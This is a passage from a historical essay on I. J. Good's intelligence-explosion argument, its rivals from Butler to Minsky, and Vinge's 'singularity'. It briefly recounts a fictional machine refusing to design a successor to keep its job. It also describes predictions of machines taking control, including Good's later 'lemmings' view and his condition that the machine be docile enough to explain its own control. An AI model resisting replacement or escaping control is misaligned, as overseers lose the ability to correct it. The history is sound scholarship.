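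He also suggested that an automaton could reward itself whenever it found a better way to classify its experiences, and so improve without any response from outside. This is closer to a system improving itself than anything in the 1951 review. But Good used the hierarchy to speculate about the layers of the cortex, and he didn't mention it again when he discussed the explosion.

The date of the lecture rules out some explanations of where the idea came from. Barrat suggests that Good might have been thinking about the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's assassination and the war in Southeast Asia in the years "leading up to his creating the intelligence explosion concept". But the missile crisis was almost four years after the lecture, and Kennedy died seven months after Good had finished the first draft of the 1965 paper. Barrat also says that IBM asked Good to evaluate the perceptron in 1960,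 but according to Good's CV he did that job in 1958–59.

Barrat has better evidence when he cites a 1996 interview in which Good told his former student David L. Banks that an interest in neural networks had led him to write the 1965 paper. The IBM lecture is consistent with that account, because Good introduced the intelligence explosion at the end of an evaluation of a neural network.

### The chapter of 1962

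*The Scientist Speculates* was a collection of speculative pieces that Good edited with A. J. Mayne and the biologist John Maynard Smith. Good's chapter, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, cites work from 1961 and describes a book that appeared in 1962 as "forthcoming", so he must have written the chapter in 1961 or 1962.

This version has the most detail about how people would get to the first machine. Good reasoned that evolution spent billions of years on the human baby but only about a million of them on human forms, so the hard part is everything that came before. His route goes like this:

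1. Build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard.
2. At many times the expense, build one with the latent intelligence of a baby.
3. For a small percentage more, reach the level of the baby Newton, or better.
4. Educate this machine and teach it how it is constructed.
5. Ask it to design a machine that is larger and far more economical.

At this stage, he wrote, there would "unquestionably be an explosive development in science". He expected huge monthly advances in medicine and other pressing fields, and thought human scientists might end up in a minor role. An endnote defines "explosive" as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science".

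The endnote also shows that Good was following his own earlier work, because it cites his 1951 review and his IBM lecture as the sources of the idea.

He gave far more attention here to how people would live with the machines. The machines would need proper "motivation", and he considered the objection that a machine can't have any because it feels neither pleasure nor pain. He replied that a homing missile behaves as if it were motivated, and that machines might turn out to have feelings after all. The machines would cause overpopulation by eliminating disease, and unemployment by designing efficient robots, so they would have to offer political and economic advice to compensate for these problems.

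Good wanted there to be only one machine eventually, controlled by the United Nations, to prevent conflict between machines. He was also optimistic about what would happen if the first two were American and Russian. They might meet at a summit conference, decide to connect themselves into a single machine, and so bring about world government. He qualified this with "presumably" but gave no argument for it.

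Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978, 20 years after the IBM lecture, so he had evidently kept his central estimate and dropped the margin of error.

He was also most open in this chapter about how the argument could fail. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, which is one way Chalmers's proportionality thesis could be false, though he thought it more likely than not that there was none. He suggested in an endnote that a brain above a certain size might run into insuperable problems of organisation, as businesses and countries can. This might explain why people aren't much more intelligent than they are, but he preferred other explanations, such as that a bigger head would make people top-heavy, which wouldn't be a problem for a machine. If there was a ceiling, he thought the main hope of an explosive development would lie in specially bred men and women.

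One of the book's editors added a different doubt in square brackets at the end. Some scientific problems might be so difficult that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time over them. The editor's example, psychical research, is dated, but the objection is serious because Good had not distinguished growth in machine intelligence from faster scientific progress. Machines could become much more intelligent without science speeding up to match.

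### How the argument changed

| | Review, 1951 | Lecture, December 1958 | Chapter, 1962 | Paper, 1965 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | None, only a threshold at self-programming | A "good enough" machine designs a better one | A machine at Newton's level or better learns its own construction and designs a larger, cheaper one | A machine that surpasses people at all intellectual work also surpasses them at design |
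| Use of "explosion" | Absent | "Explosion", in quotation marks | "Explosive development in science" | "Intelligence explosion" |
| Condition on control | None | People give the machines the aim of serving them | Proper "motivation", and eventually one machine under the United Nations | The machine is docile enough to tell people how to control it |
| Outcome | "A modern oracle" | Utopia or extermination, and no need to work | Rapid scientific progress, overpopulation, unemployment, perhaps world government | Human intelligence left far behind, with survival or redundancy |
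| Expected date | None | 1972 to 1988 | 1978 | After about 1980, by implication |

The last entry in the table comes from the 1965 paper, in which Good expected that by about 1980 people and computers working closely together would achieve things impressive enough to attract large grants for further development. This implies that the ultraintelligent machine would arrive after 1978.

In 1958 Good did not specify what would explode. In 1962 he wrote that science would develop explosively, and only in the 1965 paper did he describe an explosion of intelligence. The last change matters most because Good could then predict that machines would become more and more intelligent without assuming that science would also progress, for example by curing a disease.

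Good's reasoning also became more rigorous. The argument in the IBM lecture depends on the phrase "good enough". If that just means good enough to design a better machine, the first step assumes what it needs to prove. In 1962 Good dealt with this by describing the machine's education. By the 1965 paper he could deduce the machine's skill at design from its definition, which is why writers quote the later version. But the definition is so demanding that the open question becomes whether anyone can build such a machine.

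Good was more cautious in 1965 than in 1962 about how much more it would take to go beyond ordinary human intelligence. In 1962 he thought it would take only a small percentage more to get from a baby to a baby Newton or better. In the 1965 paper, he thought it "fairly probable" that doubling the cost of a machine with ordinary human intelligence would produce an ultraintelligent one. He gave no calculation for either guess.

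Good's treatment of control became less reassuring. In 1958 people were supposed to give the machines a purpose, which at least left the responsibility with someone who could act in advance. In the 1965 passage, people depend on the machine to explain how to control it, which helps only if it is already docile enough to tell them the truth. He had also stated the possibility of extermination outright at IBM, but in 1965 he used the milder word "redundant". Readers who know Good only from the famous passage therefore get his best argument but a weaker warning than he gave in 1958.

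Good gave no timetable for successive machines in any version. In 1958 he expected a short transition, and in 1962 he expected monthly strides, but he never argued that each generation would take less time than the one before. What he wrote is therefore consistent with generations arriving either at a steady pace or at ever shorter intervals. By 1965 he was describing a series of improvements rather than a single one. Near the start of that year's paper, he says that all later machines will be the work of ultraintelligent ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

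Judging by these texts, Good was using "explosion" for the result of machines designing machines by December 1958, and he already had the argument in bare form. The phrase "intelligence explosion" and the deduction from the definition first appear in the paper he drafted in April 1963, though he may have used either in his talks over the previous six months.

### Whether anyone else had made the point

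Good's references for the intelligence explosion lead only to his own work. He may not have looked for other sources, but he was normally careful to give credit, even for small things. In the 1965 paper, he credits the mathematician Max Newman with the idea that a mathematician might use a computer as "rough paper", citing a private communication from 1946. In a historical note on the hierarchical structure of mental processes, he goes back to the anatomist Franz Joseph Gall, who wrote in the 1810s. In the 1962 chapter, he acknowledges another private communication, from R. A. Fairthorne, about the risk of drawing conclusions from neural networks that are too small. Given these habits, he would probably have cited a colleague for the explosion if he had remembered one. He discusses Turing's 1950 paper on thinking machines at the start of the 1962 chapter but doesn't credit him with the explosion,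 although Turing may have influenced him anyway.

Good never claimed to be the first. His remark that the point is "seldom" made outside science fiction implies that someone had made it in science fiction. He mentions a story in which a machine refused to design a better one because it didn't want to lose its job, though he gives no title or author. He had raised the same difficulty in the 1962 chapter, where he wrote that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself, but he didn't mention a story there. Both times he proposed that the machine could improve itself, by growing larger or by acquiring new equipment, so that no successor would replace it.

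B. V. Bowden said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good had heard someone say much the same thing at the IEEE meetings. He concluded from these remarks that "highly intelligent people can overlook the 'intelligence explosion'".

Bowden was an insider who had edited *Faster Than Thought*, a collection on digital computing machines whose contributors included Turing and Maurice Wilkes, director of the computing laboratory at Cambridge. If he could talk publicly about machines with human intelligence without asking what they would do next, the argument can't have been common knowledge among British computer specialists.

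But one joke on television is limited evidence, and the only record of it here is Good's paraphrase. Bowden may have known the argument and not believed it, or he may just have wanted to be funny. Good agreed with him that a machine with only ordinary abilities would be uneconomical. But Bowden treated the human level as the end point, while Good thought that anyone who could reach it could go well beyond it for about twice the money.

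Good's choice of outlets is another reason to believe that few people knew the argument. Before 1965, he had published it in a research report for IBM and in a collection of speculations, and had hinted at it in a book review. Someone who followed computing closely could easily have missed all three.

### "Survival" and "extinction"

Barrat also reports that Good later thought the word "survival" in the opening sentence of the 1965 paper should be "extinction". This claim should be treated carefully because it comes from one writer and concerns a document that hardly anyone has seen.

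After Good died on 5 April 2009 (Virginia Tech, *In Memoriam*, 2009), Barrat went to Blacksburg, Virginia, to talk to his friends. One of them, Leslie Pendleton, had started as Good's assistant in 1980 and had looked after his affairs ever since. She told Barrat from memory that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion, but said she would have to look through his papers before she could say more. On Barrat's last day there, she remembered that the occasion was the Computer Pioneer Award of the IEEE Computer Society, which Good received in 1998. He had written a biography of himself for it, which nobody read out at the ceremony. She gave Barrat a copy.

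Good wrote the biography in the third person, as a joke. In the lines that Barrat prints, Good quotes the opening sentence of his 1965 paper, says he wrote it during the Cold War, and says he "now suspects" that "survival" should read "extinction". He wrote of himself that "he thinks we are lemmings", and that international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

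This is better evidence than Pendleton's first remark, which was made from memory years after the event, because Barrat was copying from a page in front of him. If he copied it correctly, the words are Good's own and are evidence of what Good thought in 1998. But readers have only Barrat's transcription, with at least one cut, in a book in which he argues for the same conclusion. He says himself that the discovery gave him and Good "something important in common".

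Barrat gives the wrong year for the IBM work and has Good born in 1915, whereas both Good's CV and IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good* give 9 December 1916. These errors are in his retelling of Good's life, which he based on interviews and notes, and they give little reason to doubt a quotation of several sentences. The IEEE Computer Society lists Good as a 1998 recipient of the award. At least some of what he prepared for the occasion was published, since Chessprogramming Wiki quotes from published excerpts of his acceptance speech. The obvious place to look for the biography is his papers at Virginia Tech.

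Barrat calls the passage a "U-turn", which is too strong. Good wrote that he suspected the word should change, and he had already named extermination as one of two possible outcomes at IBM forty years earlier. In the 1965 paper he couldn't say whether the machine's value was positive or negative. He later changed his view of which outcome was more likely, and the reason he gave, international competition, isn't in the earlier warning. In 1962 he had expected the American and Russian machines to settle their differences at a summit.

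Virginia Tech reissued the paper as a technical report in March 2005, when Good was 88. The abstract in the report's catalogue record still begins with "survival". Reprints normally keep the original wording, so this isn't evidence against the 1998 biography, but the text that people read never included Good's second thoughts.

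## Claims made for Turing, McCulloch, Minsky, Lem and science fiction

Later writers have found Good's argument in other people's work, some of it a century older than his paper. These claims often depend on a sentence or two that sound like Good, so it is worth checking whether each text has the parts that make his argument work:

- Surpassing: machines become more intelligent than people.
- Design: machines design other machines, or redesign themselves.
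- Feedback: a better machine is a better designer, so each improvement leads to the next.

Design is easy to confuse with manufacture. A lathe can cut the parts for another lathe, but a person designed the new lathe.

### Samuel Butler and other Victorians

Samuel Butler was an English sheep farmer in New Zealand before he became known as a novelist. He got a copy of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after he arrived there, and applied its ideas to machines in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius" that the Christchurch newspaper The Press printed on 13 June 1863.

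Butler thought machines were developing far faster than animals or plants. People were giving them a "self-regulating, self-acting power" that would do for machines what intellect had done for humanity. "We are ourselves creating our own successors", he wrote, and "in the course of ages" people would find themselves the inferior race. Machines would then keep people much as people keep horses and dogs. He ended by proposing that people destroy all machines immediately.

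Butler clearly describes machines surpassing people. He also saw that machines were already "begetting machinery", but by this he meant manufacture. He says the birth of new machines "will remain always in our hands", though a few lines later he allows that machines may eventually develop reproductive organs. In his scheme, usefulness to people takes the place of Darwin's natural selection, so the improvements come from human choices. Since the machines design nothing, becoming cleverer doesn't help them produce better successors.

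Butler returned to the subject in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), which Taylor and Dorin (2020) quote at length in *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter of their history of self-reproducing machines. One character asks how many machines were not systematically produced by other machines. The novel also has something close to feedback, since there "seem no limits to the results of accumulated improvements" passed down from one generation of machines to the next. But in the novel people still spend the "labour and time and thought" needed to make machines breed better, because it pays and the machines exploit their greed. The machines therefore improve only as fast as human inventors can improve them, however good the machines get.

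Taylor and Dorin see "glimmerings" of the technological singularity in Butler's writing from the 1860s and trace such ideas at least that far back. This is fair on their definition of the singularity as a profound change in civilisation that follows from machines with greater than human intelligence. Butler describes the outcome of an intelligence explosion as Good defined it, but not the mechanism.

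Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, came closer in one respect when he read a paper called "Ye Machine" to a Cambridge discussion society in about 1867. He imagined a machine that could learn by association. When two of its wheels turned together, it joined them with a loose band, which tightened each time they did so again, until turning one wheel would turn the other. Marshall added that the machine might make others like itself, with small accidental differences, and that natural selection would favour the ones that suited their surroundings. A very powerful machine might "discover laws that we have not yet attained to". He thus described machines that surpass people and machines whose descendants improve, but the improvement comes from accident and selection, as it can in von Neumann's lectures some eighty years later.

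Marshall's paper shows why resemblance is weak evidence of influence. "Ye Machine" was not published until 1994, so Good almost certainly did not know about it when he wrote his 1965 paper. Yet Marshall's tightening bands closely resemble Hebb's theory that cells which fire together form assemblies, and Good based much of that paper on Hebb.

Butler himself may have made this mistake. He thought the novelist George Eliot had "cribbed" *Erewhon* for a chapter of her last book (1879), in which machines learn to repair and reproduce themselves and make even the most skilled people redundant. Taylor and Dorin think she could have arrived at the idea independently, because she knew Darwin and read his book within days of its publication.

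Some people still found the missing step absurd. In 1891 the American writer Wilford Hall denied something very close to what Good later asserted. He supported his argument that life needs a creator by saying that no inventor expects a machine "to evolve other inventions even still more complex than itself".

### Machines that design machines in the pulp magazines

The British author S. Fowler Wright published the story "Automata" in the American magazine *Weird Tales* in 1929. According to Taylor and Dorin's *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, the machines in the story stop needing people, reproduce, and learn to design their own offspring, and the human race dies out.

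The better-known claim is for John W. Campbell, an American who later became an influential editor of science fiction. The blog post *John W Campbell, Jr's "The Last Evolution" (short story, singularity, free)* (2009), on Variety SF, files one of his stories under "singularity" and says that its machines go into "superfast evolution". The story is set in the twenty-sixth century, when machines do all the work and people mostly play games. Aliens attack, with weapons that kill every living thing and leave machines unharmed. Campbell (1932), in *The Last Evolution*, then describes a rapid series of inventions:

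1. The science-machines pool their knowledge and build a new kind of brain, F-1, in a day.
2. F-1 follows up a human scientist's hunch about hydrogen and builds F-2, which can turn matter entirely into energy. The effort wrecks F-1's generators. F-2 says that repairing them is "not worth it, my type is better".
3. F-2 builds a power plant nearly five hundred feet high and uses it to make a globe of pure force. The globe attacks its maker, and F-2 destroys it.
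4. F-2 tries again. The second globe doubles in size, flies off into space and sends the aliens home.

In the story, machines surpass humans in intelligence and design better machines. A human scientist tells them that they are "far more intelligent than we even now", and F-1 and F-2 each design something better than themselves. The story also includes an early example of a machine losing control of its successor. By the end, aliens have killed everyone on Earth, though the machines tried to save them.

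The story has feedback only up to a point. Human intuition plays a part, since F-1 starts from the scientist's hunch and F-2 says it will make what the humans "hinted". The series also stops. F-2 narrates the story about 125,000 years later, when the solar system is full of beings of force that it calls "eternal, and omniscient". It mentions no later type, which fits the story's title. The characters explain the machines' advantage mainly by how quickly they can think and change, and don't make Good's point that design is itself intellectual work.

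Campbell's 1935 story "The Machine", which he wrote as Don A. Stuart, may be closer still. In Taylor and Dorin's summary, a people on another planet build a thinking machine and give it the task of making better versions of itself. The machine does the improving from the outset, without an invasion to prompt it. But the story is about its owners, whom the machine looks after so well that they degenerate and begin to worship it. It leaves so that they can learn to live without it. Campbell is interested in human laziness, and he uses self-improvement to explain how such a capable machine could exist.

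Later magazine stories also used the idea. In Philip K. Dick's "Second Variety" (1953), robots built for a war between East and West start designing new robots that are increasingly sophisticated and human-looking. Good therefore had grounds for saying that science fiction had made the point. Campbell had described machines designing better machines 26 years before Good's lecture at IBM. But Good claimed that an explosion would happen and gave a reason, which a story doesn't have to do. Campbell has a strong claim to an early description of the process but a much weaker claim to the argument.

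Good wrote that it is "sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously". He then mentions a story in which a machine refuses to design a better one for fear of losing its job. This story remains unidentified. It isn't *The Last Evolution*, where F-1 ruins itself to make F-2, which then dissolves what is left of F-1. Taylor and Dorin's summaries of magazine stories include no such refusal either. The story matters because its plot requires someone to expect that a machine could design a better one, and Good had read or heard of it by the time he finished revising his paper in May 1964.

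### Turing in 1951 and McCulloch in 1952

Alan Turing is the most distinguished rival claimant. He gave *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951) as a talk on The '51 Society, a BBC radio programme produced in Manchester on which a panel discussed a guest's talk each week. The regular panellists included Max Newman, the mathematician whom Good later credited with the "rough paper" idea, and Peter Hilton, who had worked with Turing and Newman at Bletchley Park.

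Turing said that once machines had started to think, it probably wouldn't take them long to "outstrip our feeble powers". They wouldn't die, and they could talk to each other to "sharpen their wits". He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Butler's *Erewhon*. Turing presents this as a real forecast that machines will surpass people, and he expects it to happen quickly, whereas Butler had allowed ages.

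Turing also describes a kind of feedback, in which machines get better by talking to each other and so become better company for each other. But he doesn't have them design anything. Two chess players can improve by playing each other every day without getting better brains. Similarly, machines that improve through conversation may eventually reach the limits of how their makers built them. Good's machines can go past any such limit by building a different machine. Turing does predict that machines will overtake people and keep improving, so it is easy to see why readers who know Good's version find it in the talk.

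Turing's reference to *Erewhon* is good evidence of influence, because he names his source. Nothing this direct links Turing with Good.

The claim for Warren McCulloch, the neurophysiologist who produced the logical model of the nerve cell with Pitts, rests on a passage from 1952. Most of it explains von Neumann's self-copying machine, which McCulloch calls "a most fascinating proposal". McCulloch adds that because the machine can learn, "it could make other machines better adapted to its environment".

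In von Neumann's lectures, a machine's offspring improve only when someone edits the description or it changes by accident. In McCulloch's version, the parent uses what it has learned to make a better machine, which is at least the beginning of design. That brings the passage closer to Good's idea of an intelligence explosion than anything in Turing's talk.

The passage still doesn't say that machines will surpass people. A machine that is better adapted to its environment might only be better at finding spare parts. McCulloch also doesn't say that the offspring will be better at making the next machine, although a reader could easily assume it. It is unclear how much of the addition is his own, since he was explaining someone else's proposal. If he got it from von Neumann in conversation, von Neumann would get the credit, but only on the basis of a witness report, as with the credit for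 "singularity".

### Samuel, Lem and Minsky, 1964 to 1966

In the autumn of 1964, Burck (1964) interviewed Arthur Samuel, a consultant to IBM's director of research, for *Will the computer outwit man?*, an article in the business magazine *Fortune*. Samuel had taught a computer to play draughts well enough to beat him consistently. He expected that programs would one day instruct a machine in "how to design and construct a second and more powerful machine", and would also tell machines how to change their own rules and how to change the way they change them. He thought this was nothing to worry about.

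This describes design, and nearly feedback, and was published before Good's paper. But Samuel insisted that people would first have to show a machine how to do any of it, and that they would need to understand more to do so. He argued that teaching a machine to be intelligent takes "a higher order of intelligence, or at least of understanding" than the intelligence being copied, so people would always stay ahead.

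This applies to intelligence the old rule that a maker must be superior to what it makes, which von Neumann had rejected for complexity. If the rule holds, Good's argument can't start, because nobody could build the first ultraintelligent machine. Samuel's own program is a difficult case for him, because he gave it a way to improve its judgement of positions and it became better at draughts than he was. He replied that it won through memory, accuracy and speed, and that it used no technique a person couldn't know. That is a reasonable description of a draughts program in 1964, but a machine that designed machines by ordinary methods, very fast and without forgetting anything, would still be a better designer than its makers.

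Samuel allowed one possible exception, a machine as complex as the brain that would act independently. He thought it about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck supported this with an estimate that copying the brain would cost more than a quintillion dollars, at five cents per cell and one cent per connection. But by his own figures, ten billion cells with ten thousand connections each, the highest number he gives, would cost about a trillion dollars, a millionth of his estimate. With his average of a hundred connections, the cost would be about $10.5 billion, well below Good's guess of a hundred billion.

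The same article includes forecasts from other AI researchers, which also stop short of Good's argument. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon imagined a computer that could "modify its own program" in light of experience, but they expected this to make it creative and didn't suggest runaway self-improvement. Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology predicted that computers would in many ways be smarter than people within thirty years, after "very smart men have worked very long hours". In this forecast, people do all the work of improving the computers.

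In the same year, the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem published *Summa Technologiae*, a long non-fiction book about the future of technology. Brown (2026) quotes it extensively in *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop*. Lem was interested in an "intelligence amplifier", and he suggested that people might build one as a "black box", without understanding it, as evolution had already done with the human brain. He thought that nothing prevented the existence of beings more intelligent than people.

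In Lem's account of how such a machine could arise, no machine designs another. In one of his examples, a giant gramophone holds a hundred trillion recorded answers, and its human designer keeps improving it until, "after a long series of redesigns", it can reason. In the route he preferred, nobody designs the result. He thought that evolution's lack of intelligence was "much more productive than our wisdom". At IBM, Good had said nearly the opposite, that engineers could do better than evolution. Both men saw promise in Rosenblatt's perceptrons, but only Good needed an intelligent designer at every stage.

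Lem's book has about 600 pages, and a passage that Brown doesn't quote might supply the missing steps. The book can't have influenced Good, who finished his revisions in May of the year it came out in Polish. It also had little chance to influence English-speaking writers, since a full English translation didn't appear until 2014. Brown mainly claims that Lem anticipated deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks, and the quotations support this claim much better than they would support a claim that he described the intelligence explosion.

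Of Minsky's writings, a 1966 article in *Scientific American* comes closest to describing an intelligence explosion. He expected "a rapid evolutionary process" to start as soon as people had written programs that could genuinely improve themselves. The machine would make itself better, along with "its model of itself", and consciousness, intuition and intelligence would start to appear.

Minsky clearly describes both feedback and design, in the form of a machine that redesigns itself. He also gives some idea of how this works, since a machine with a better model of itself can presumably make better changes. But he reverses Good's order. Good starts with a machine that surpasses people and deduces its skill at design, while Minsky starts with a program that may be much less intelligent than a person and ends with intelligence. This matches Chalmers's later point that the series doesn't have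 to begin at the human level. Minsky doesn't say in his sentence that the machine will surpass people, or explain why the improvements would keep coming. It also came nearly eight years after Good's lecture at IBM, so Minsky can't have priority over Good.

| Text | Surpassing | Design | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butler, 1863 | Yes, over ages | No, machines only help with manufacture | No |
| Butler, 1872 | Yes | No, people do the designing | Only through people |
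| Campbell, 1932 | Yes | Yes | Yes, for a few generations and with human hints |
| Campbell, 1935 | Yes | Yes, the machine works on itself | Implied by its task |
| Turing, 1951 | Yes, soon | No | Through conversation |
| McCulloch, 1952 | No | Yes, after learning | Not stated |
| Lem, 1964 | Possible | No, people or evolution do it | Not in the passages Brown quotes |
| Samuel, 1964 | Denied | Yes, once people show the machine how | Denied |
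| Minsky, 1966 | Not stated | Yes, the machine works on itself | Yes |

### The coincidence of 1966

According to one academic chapter on machine superintelligence, Good, Minsky and von Neumann "interestingly" all published on the subject in the same year, 1966. The apparent coincidence comes from the dates in the chapter's bibliography.

By 1966, von Neumann had been dead for nine years. The chapter cites an edition of his work on automata that Arthur Burks, a philosopher and computer scientist, completed after his death, and the passage about explosive growth comes from the 1949 lectures. Good's paper was ready by May 1964, and 1966 is just one of the dates that catalogues give for the volume. Only Minsky was writing in 1966. The first known dates on which they put forward their ideas are 1949 for von Neumann, December 1958 for Good and 1966 for Minsky, a span of seventeen years.

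The mistake is easy to make because a citation gives the date of the edition, not when the author had the idea. Here it makes ideas that came one after another look simultaneous. It also makes the three texts look more alike than they are, since von Neumann's passage is about complexity, not intelligence.

The passage does share some vocabulary with Good's IBM lecture. Von Neumann also spoke of a "critical size" and called the growth above it "explosive". Von Neumann's lectures were still unpublished in 1958. Good might have heard about them, but both men were speaking within fourteen years of the first atomic bombs, when critical size and explosion were obvious images to use together.

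### Did Good get the idea from Turing?

The same chapter describes Good, Minsky and von Neumann as echoing Turing. This seems plausible for Good, because he had worked under Turing at Bletchley Park. If Turing explained the intelligence explosion to him there, Good's lecture and papers would be the written record of Turing's argument.

Good and Turing certainly knew each other well, and there is testimony about what they discussed. Donald Michie, a younger codebreaker who later became a pioneer of AI in Britain, recalled in 2002 that the three of them used to talk during the war about machines that could learn. According to Michie, they were especially interested in Turing's idea of a "child machine", which people would educate instead of programming it with everything it needed to know. Michie was recalling these conversations nearly sixty years later, but he took part in them, and his account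 fits Turing's 1950 paper on thinking machines, which proposed building such a machine.

Something like Turing's child machine appears in Good's 1962 chapter, which begins by discussing Turing's 1950 paper and goes on to the plan for educating a machine with a baby's latent intelligence. It is reasonable to think this idea owes something to Turing. But a child machine is a way to build the first intelligent machine, and the idea doesn't cover what that machine will do next.

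Turing's 1950 paper also contains the best candidate for a source of the word "explosion". Turing compared a mind to an atomic pile. In a pile below the critical size, a disturbance from outside dies away. He thought most human minds respond to a new idea in much the same way, but that in a few, which are above the critical size, one idea sets off many more. He then asked whether a machine could be like that. Eight years later, Good told IBM about a critical size and an explosion. But Turing's chain reaction consists of ideas inside a single mind, while Good's consists of machines that design machines. Good might have borrowed the image, though the evidence for this is the resemblance and the fact that he had read the paper by 1962.

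There are better reasons to doubt that Good got the argument itself from Turing. Good's 1951 review names Turing and imagines a superhuman machine, so it was a natural place to mention the intelligence explosion if he had known the idea since the war. But he went no further than a machine that does its own programming. Turing's radio talk of the same year also discusses machines surpassing people, but it doesn't mention machines that design machines, the step he and Good are supposed to have discussed at Bletchley.

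Good was also willing to credit Turing for other ideas, but he cited only himself for the intelligence explosion. In 1953 he published a statistical method for estimating how common different species are from a sample, including species missing from it. He said the central formula came from Turing, and statisticians now call it the Good–Turing estimator. He acknowledged Turing by name even though the wartime work was still secret.

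Good could still have heard the idea from Turing, forgotten the conversation and later taken the idea for his own, as people sometimes do with their friends' ideas. Turing died in 1954, before Good had published the argument, so no one had a reason to ask him about it. But Turing would have to have told Good something that he left out of his own 1950 paper and 1951 talk. Michie's recollection supports a debt to Turing for the idea of a machine that learns like a child. The only evidence that Good got the intelligence explosion from Turing is that the two men knew each other and were interested in the same questions.

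## Vernor Vinge and the technological singularity

Ulam had used the word "singularity" by the end of 1957 without making the argument for an intelligence explosion. Good had made that argument by the end of 1958 without using the word. Vernor Vinge combined the two by using the word for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. Vinge (1944–2024) was a professor of mathematics at San Diego State University until 2000, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*, and had published science fiction since 1965.

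Vinge first used the word "singularity" this way in print in a January 1983 magazine column. He dated his first use of it to a panel discussion a few months earlier.

### The panel of August 1982

All the evidence about the panel comes from Vinge, who described it in at least four interviews. The first appeared in the magazine *Locus* in January 2001, and the entry for *Singularity* in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reprints the relevant part. Vinge said it occurred to him on a scientific panel in 1982 that if anyone ever built a human-equivalent intelligence, things would very soon be very different, since "the creative impetus would not be from us". He said this was the first time he used the term "technological singularity".

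In a 2003 interview with Jayme Lynn Blaschke, Vinge identified the occasion as AAAI-82, the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. In a 2012 interview, broadcast by Geek's Guide to the Galaxy and reprinted in Lightspeed as *Vernor Vinge*, he recalled being at a conference with Minsky and on a panel with the science-fiction writers Robert Sheckley and Jim Hogan.

AAAI, which ran the conference, confirms that it took place on 18–20 August 1982 at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Pittsburgh. But its page lists only the organisers and the programme committee, so it doesn't confirm the panel or anything Vinge said there. His recollections, the earliest from more than eighteen years later, agree on the year but differ slightly on the wording. He gave the full phrase in 2001 and just "singularity" in a 2008 interview. In 2012 he qualified his claim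 to have first used the term there with "I think". Sheckley and Hogan had both died by then.

According to the 2012 interview, Vinge argued on the panel that people could at least understand the consequences of earlier inventions, even unexpected ones. He liked to illustrate this with Mark Twain, who would need only a day or two to understand the twenty-first century if a time machine brought him there. Nobody could explain the same world to a goldfish, and people would be in the goldfish's position with superhuman intelligence in charge.

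In an interview that Orban (2024) published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* after Vinge's death, Vinge also recalled an objection from the roboticist Hans Moravec, whom he first met at the conference. Moravec told him that he agreed with everything except the word "singularity". Moravec said that anyone who took part in the change would find it smooth and perfectly clear, and that he intended to "ride that curve".

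The physics of black holes helps to explain the disagreement between Vinge and Moravec. At the centre of a black hole is a singularity, where the equations of general relativity stop giving answers. Around it is the event horizon, a boundary that light cannot escape. An observer outside cannot see past the horizon, but someone falling into a very large black hole crosses it without noticing anything special. Moravec expected to be like the person falling in. He accepted that unenhanced people wouldn't be able to follow what happened next, and objected only that the word "singularity" implies a break for everybody. Vinge partly conceded this in 2008, when he told Orban that the unintelligibility might be "a moot point" if people became smarter along the way.

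Even if Vinge remembered the panel perfectly, it would move his first use of the word back by only about five months, so it matters little for priority.

### The word in print, 1983 to 1989

Vinge's column in *Omni* was about 900 words long. In the passage quoted by the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he predicts that people will soon create intelligences greater than their own. Human history will then have reached "a kind of singularity", a transition he calls "intellectual" and "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He uses the word "singularity" twice in the passage but does not use the phrase "technological singularity".

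His image combines two parts of a black hole. The knotted space-time is at the centre, where theory fails, but the horizon makes a black hole impenetrable to an observer. By 2012 he was explaining the comparison in terms of what an outsider can learn. Under general relativity, an outsider can learn only a black hole's mass, spin and electric charge, and he thought people would know similarly little about a world run by superhuman minds.

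Much of the passage is about fiction. Vinge writes that the singularity "already haunts a number of science-fiction writers", because it makes realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible. He says a story set more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between, so that the world remains intelligible. Vinge had this problem himself. He told Blaschke that he liked grand stories with interstellar empires, which now seemed likely to belong to an era after humans. One solution was an enormous disaster. Another, which he used in his later novels, was a galaxy divided into zones, with superhuman intelligence impossible in some of them.

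*Marooned in Realtime* (1986) uses a third solution and leaves the event out. The characters have skipped some fifty million years into the future, and the rest of humanity disappeared in the twenty-third century while they were outside time. They argue about the cause without settling it, and one theory is that humanity turned into something greater. The novel came out three years after the column, so its vocabulary has no bearing on who was first.

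Other writers had picked up the word by the end of the decade. In Marc Stiegler's story "The Gentle Seduction", which *Analog* printed in April 1989, a character asks whether the listener has ever heard of Singularity and attributes it to "Vernor and Vinge". Despite the mistake in the name, this is good evidence of Vinge's influence four years before his famous essay. The character says Singularity will come when technology changes so fast that the effort of keeping up will "overwhelm us". This definition is closer to Ulam's sentence than to Vinge's column because it leaves out superhuman intelligence, which was the new part of Vinge's idea.

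### What the 1993 essay added to Good's argument

*The Coming Technological Singularity* has the full phrase in its title. In the text, Vinge mostly writes "the Singularity", with a capital letter, and defines it by its cause, the creation of "entities with greater than human intelligence". He lists four ways this could happen:

1. Computers become superhumanly intelligent.
2. Large computer networks "wake up", together with the people who use them.
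3. Links between people and computers become so close that the users count as superhuman.
4. Biologists improve the human brain.

Good had kept specially bred people as a fallback, but Vinge's singularity doesn't require an artificial mind. He thought enhancing people was probably much easier than building an AI from scratch, since in people "the hardest development problems have already been solved".

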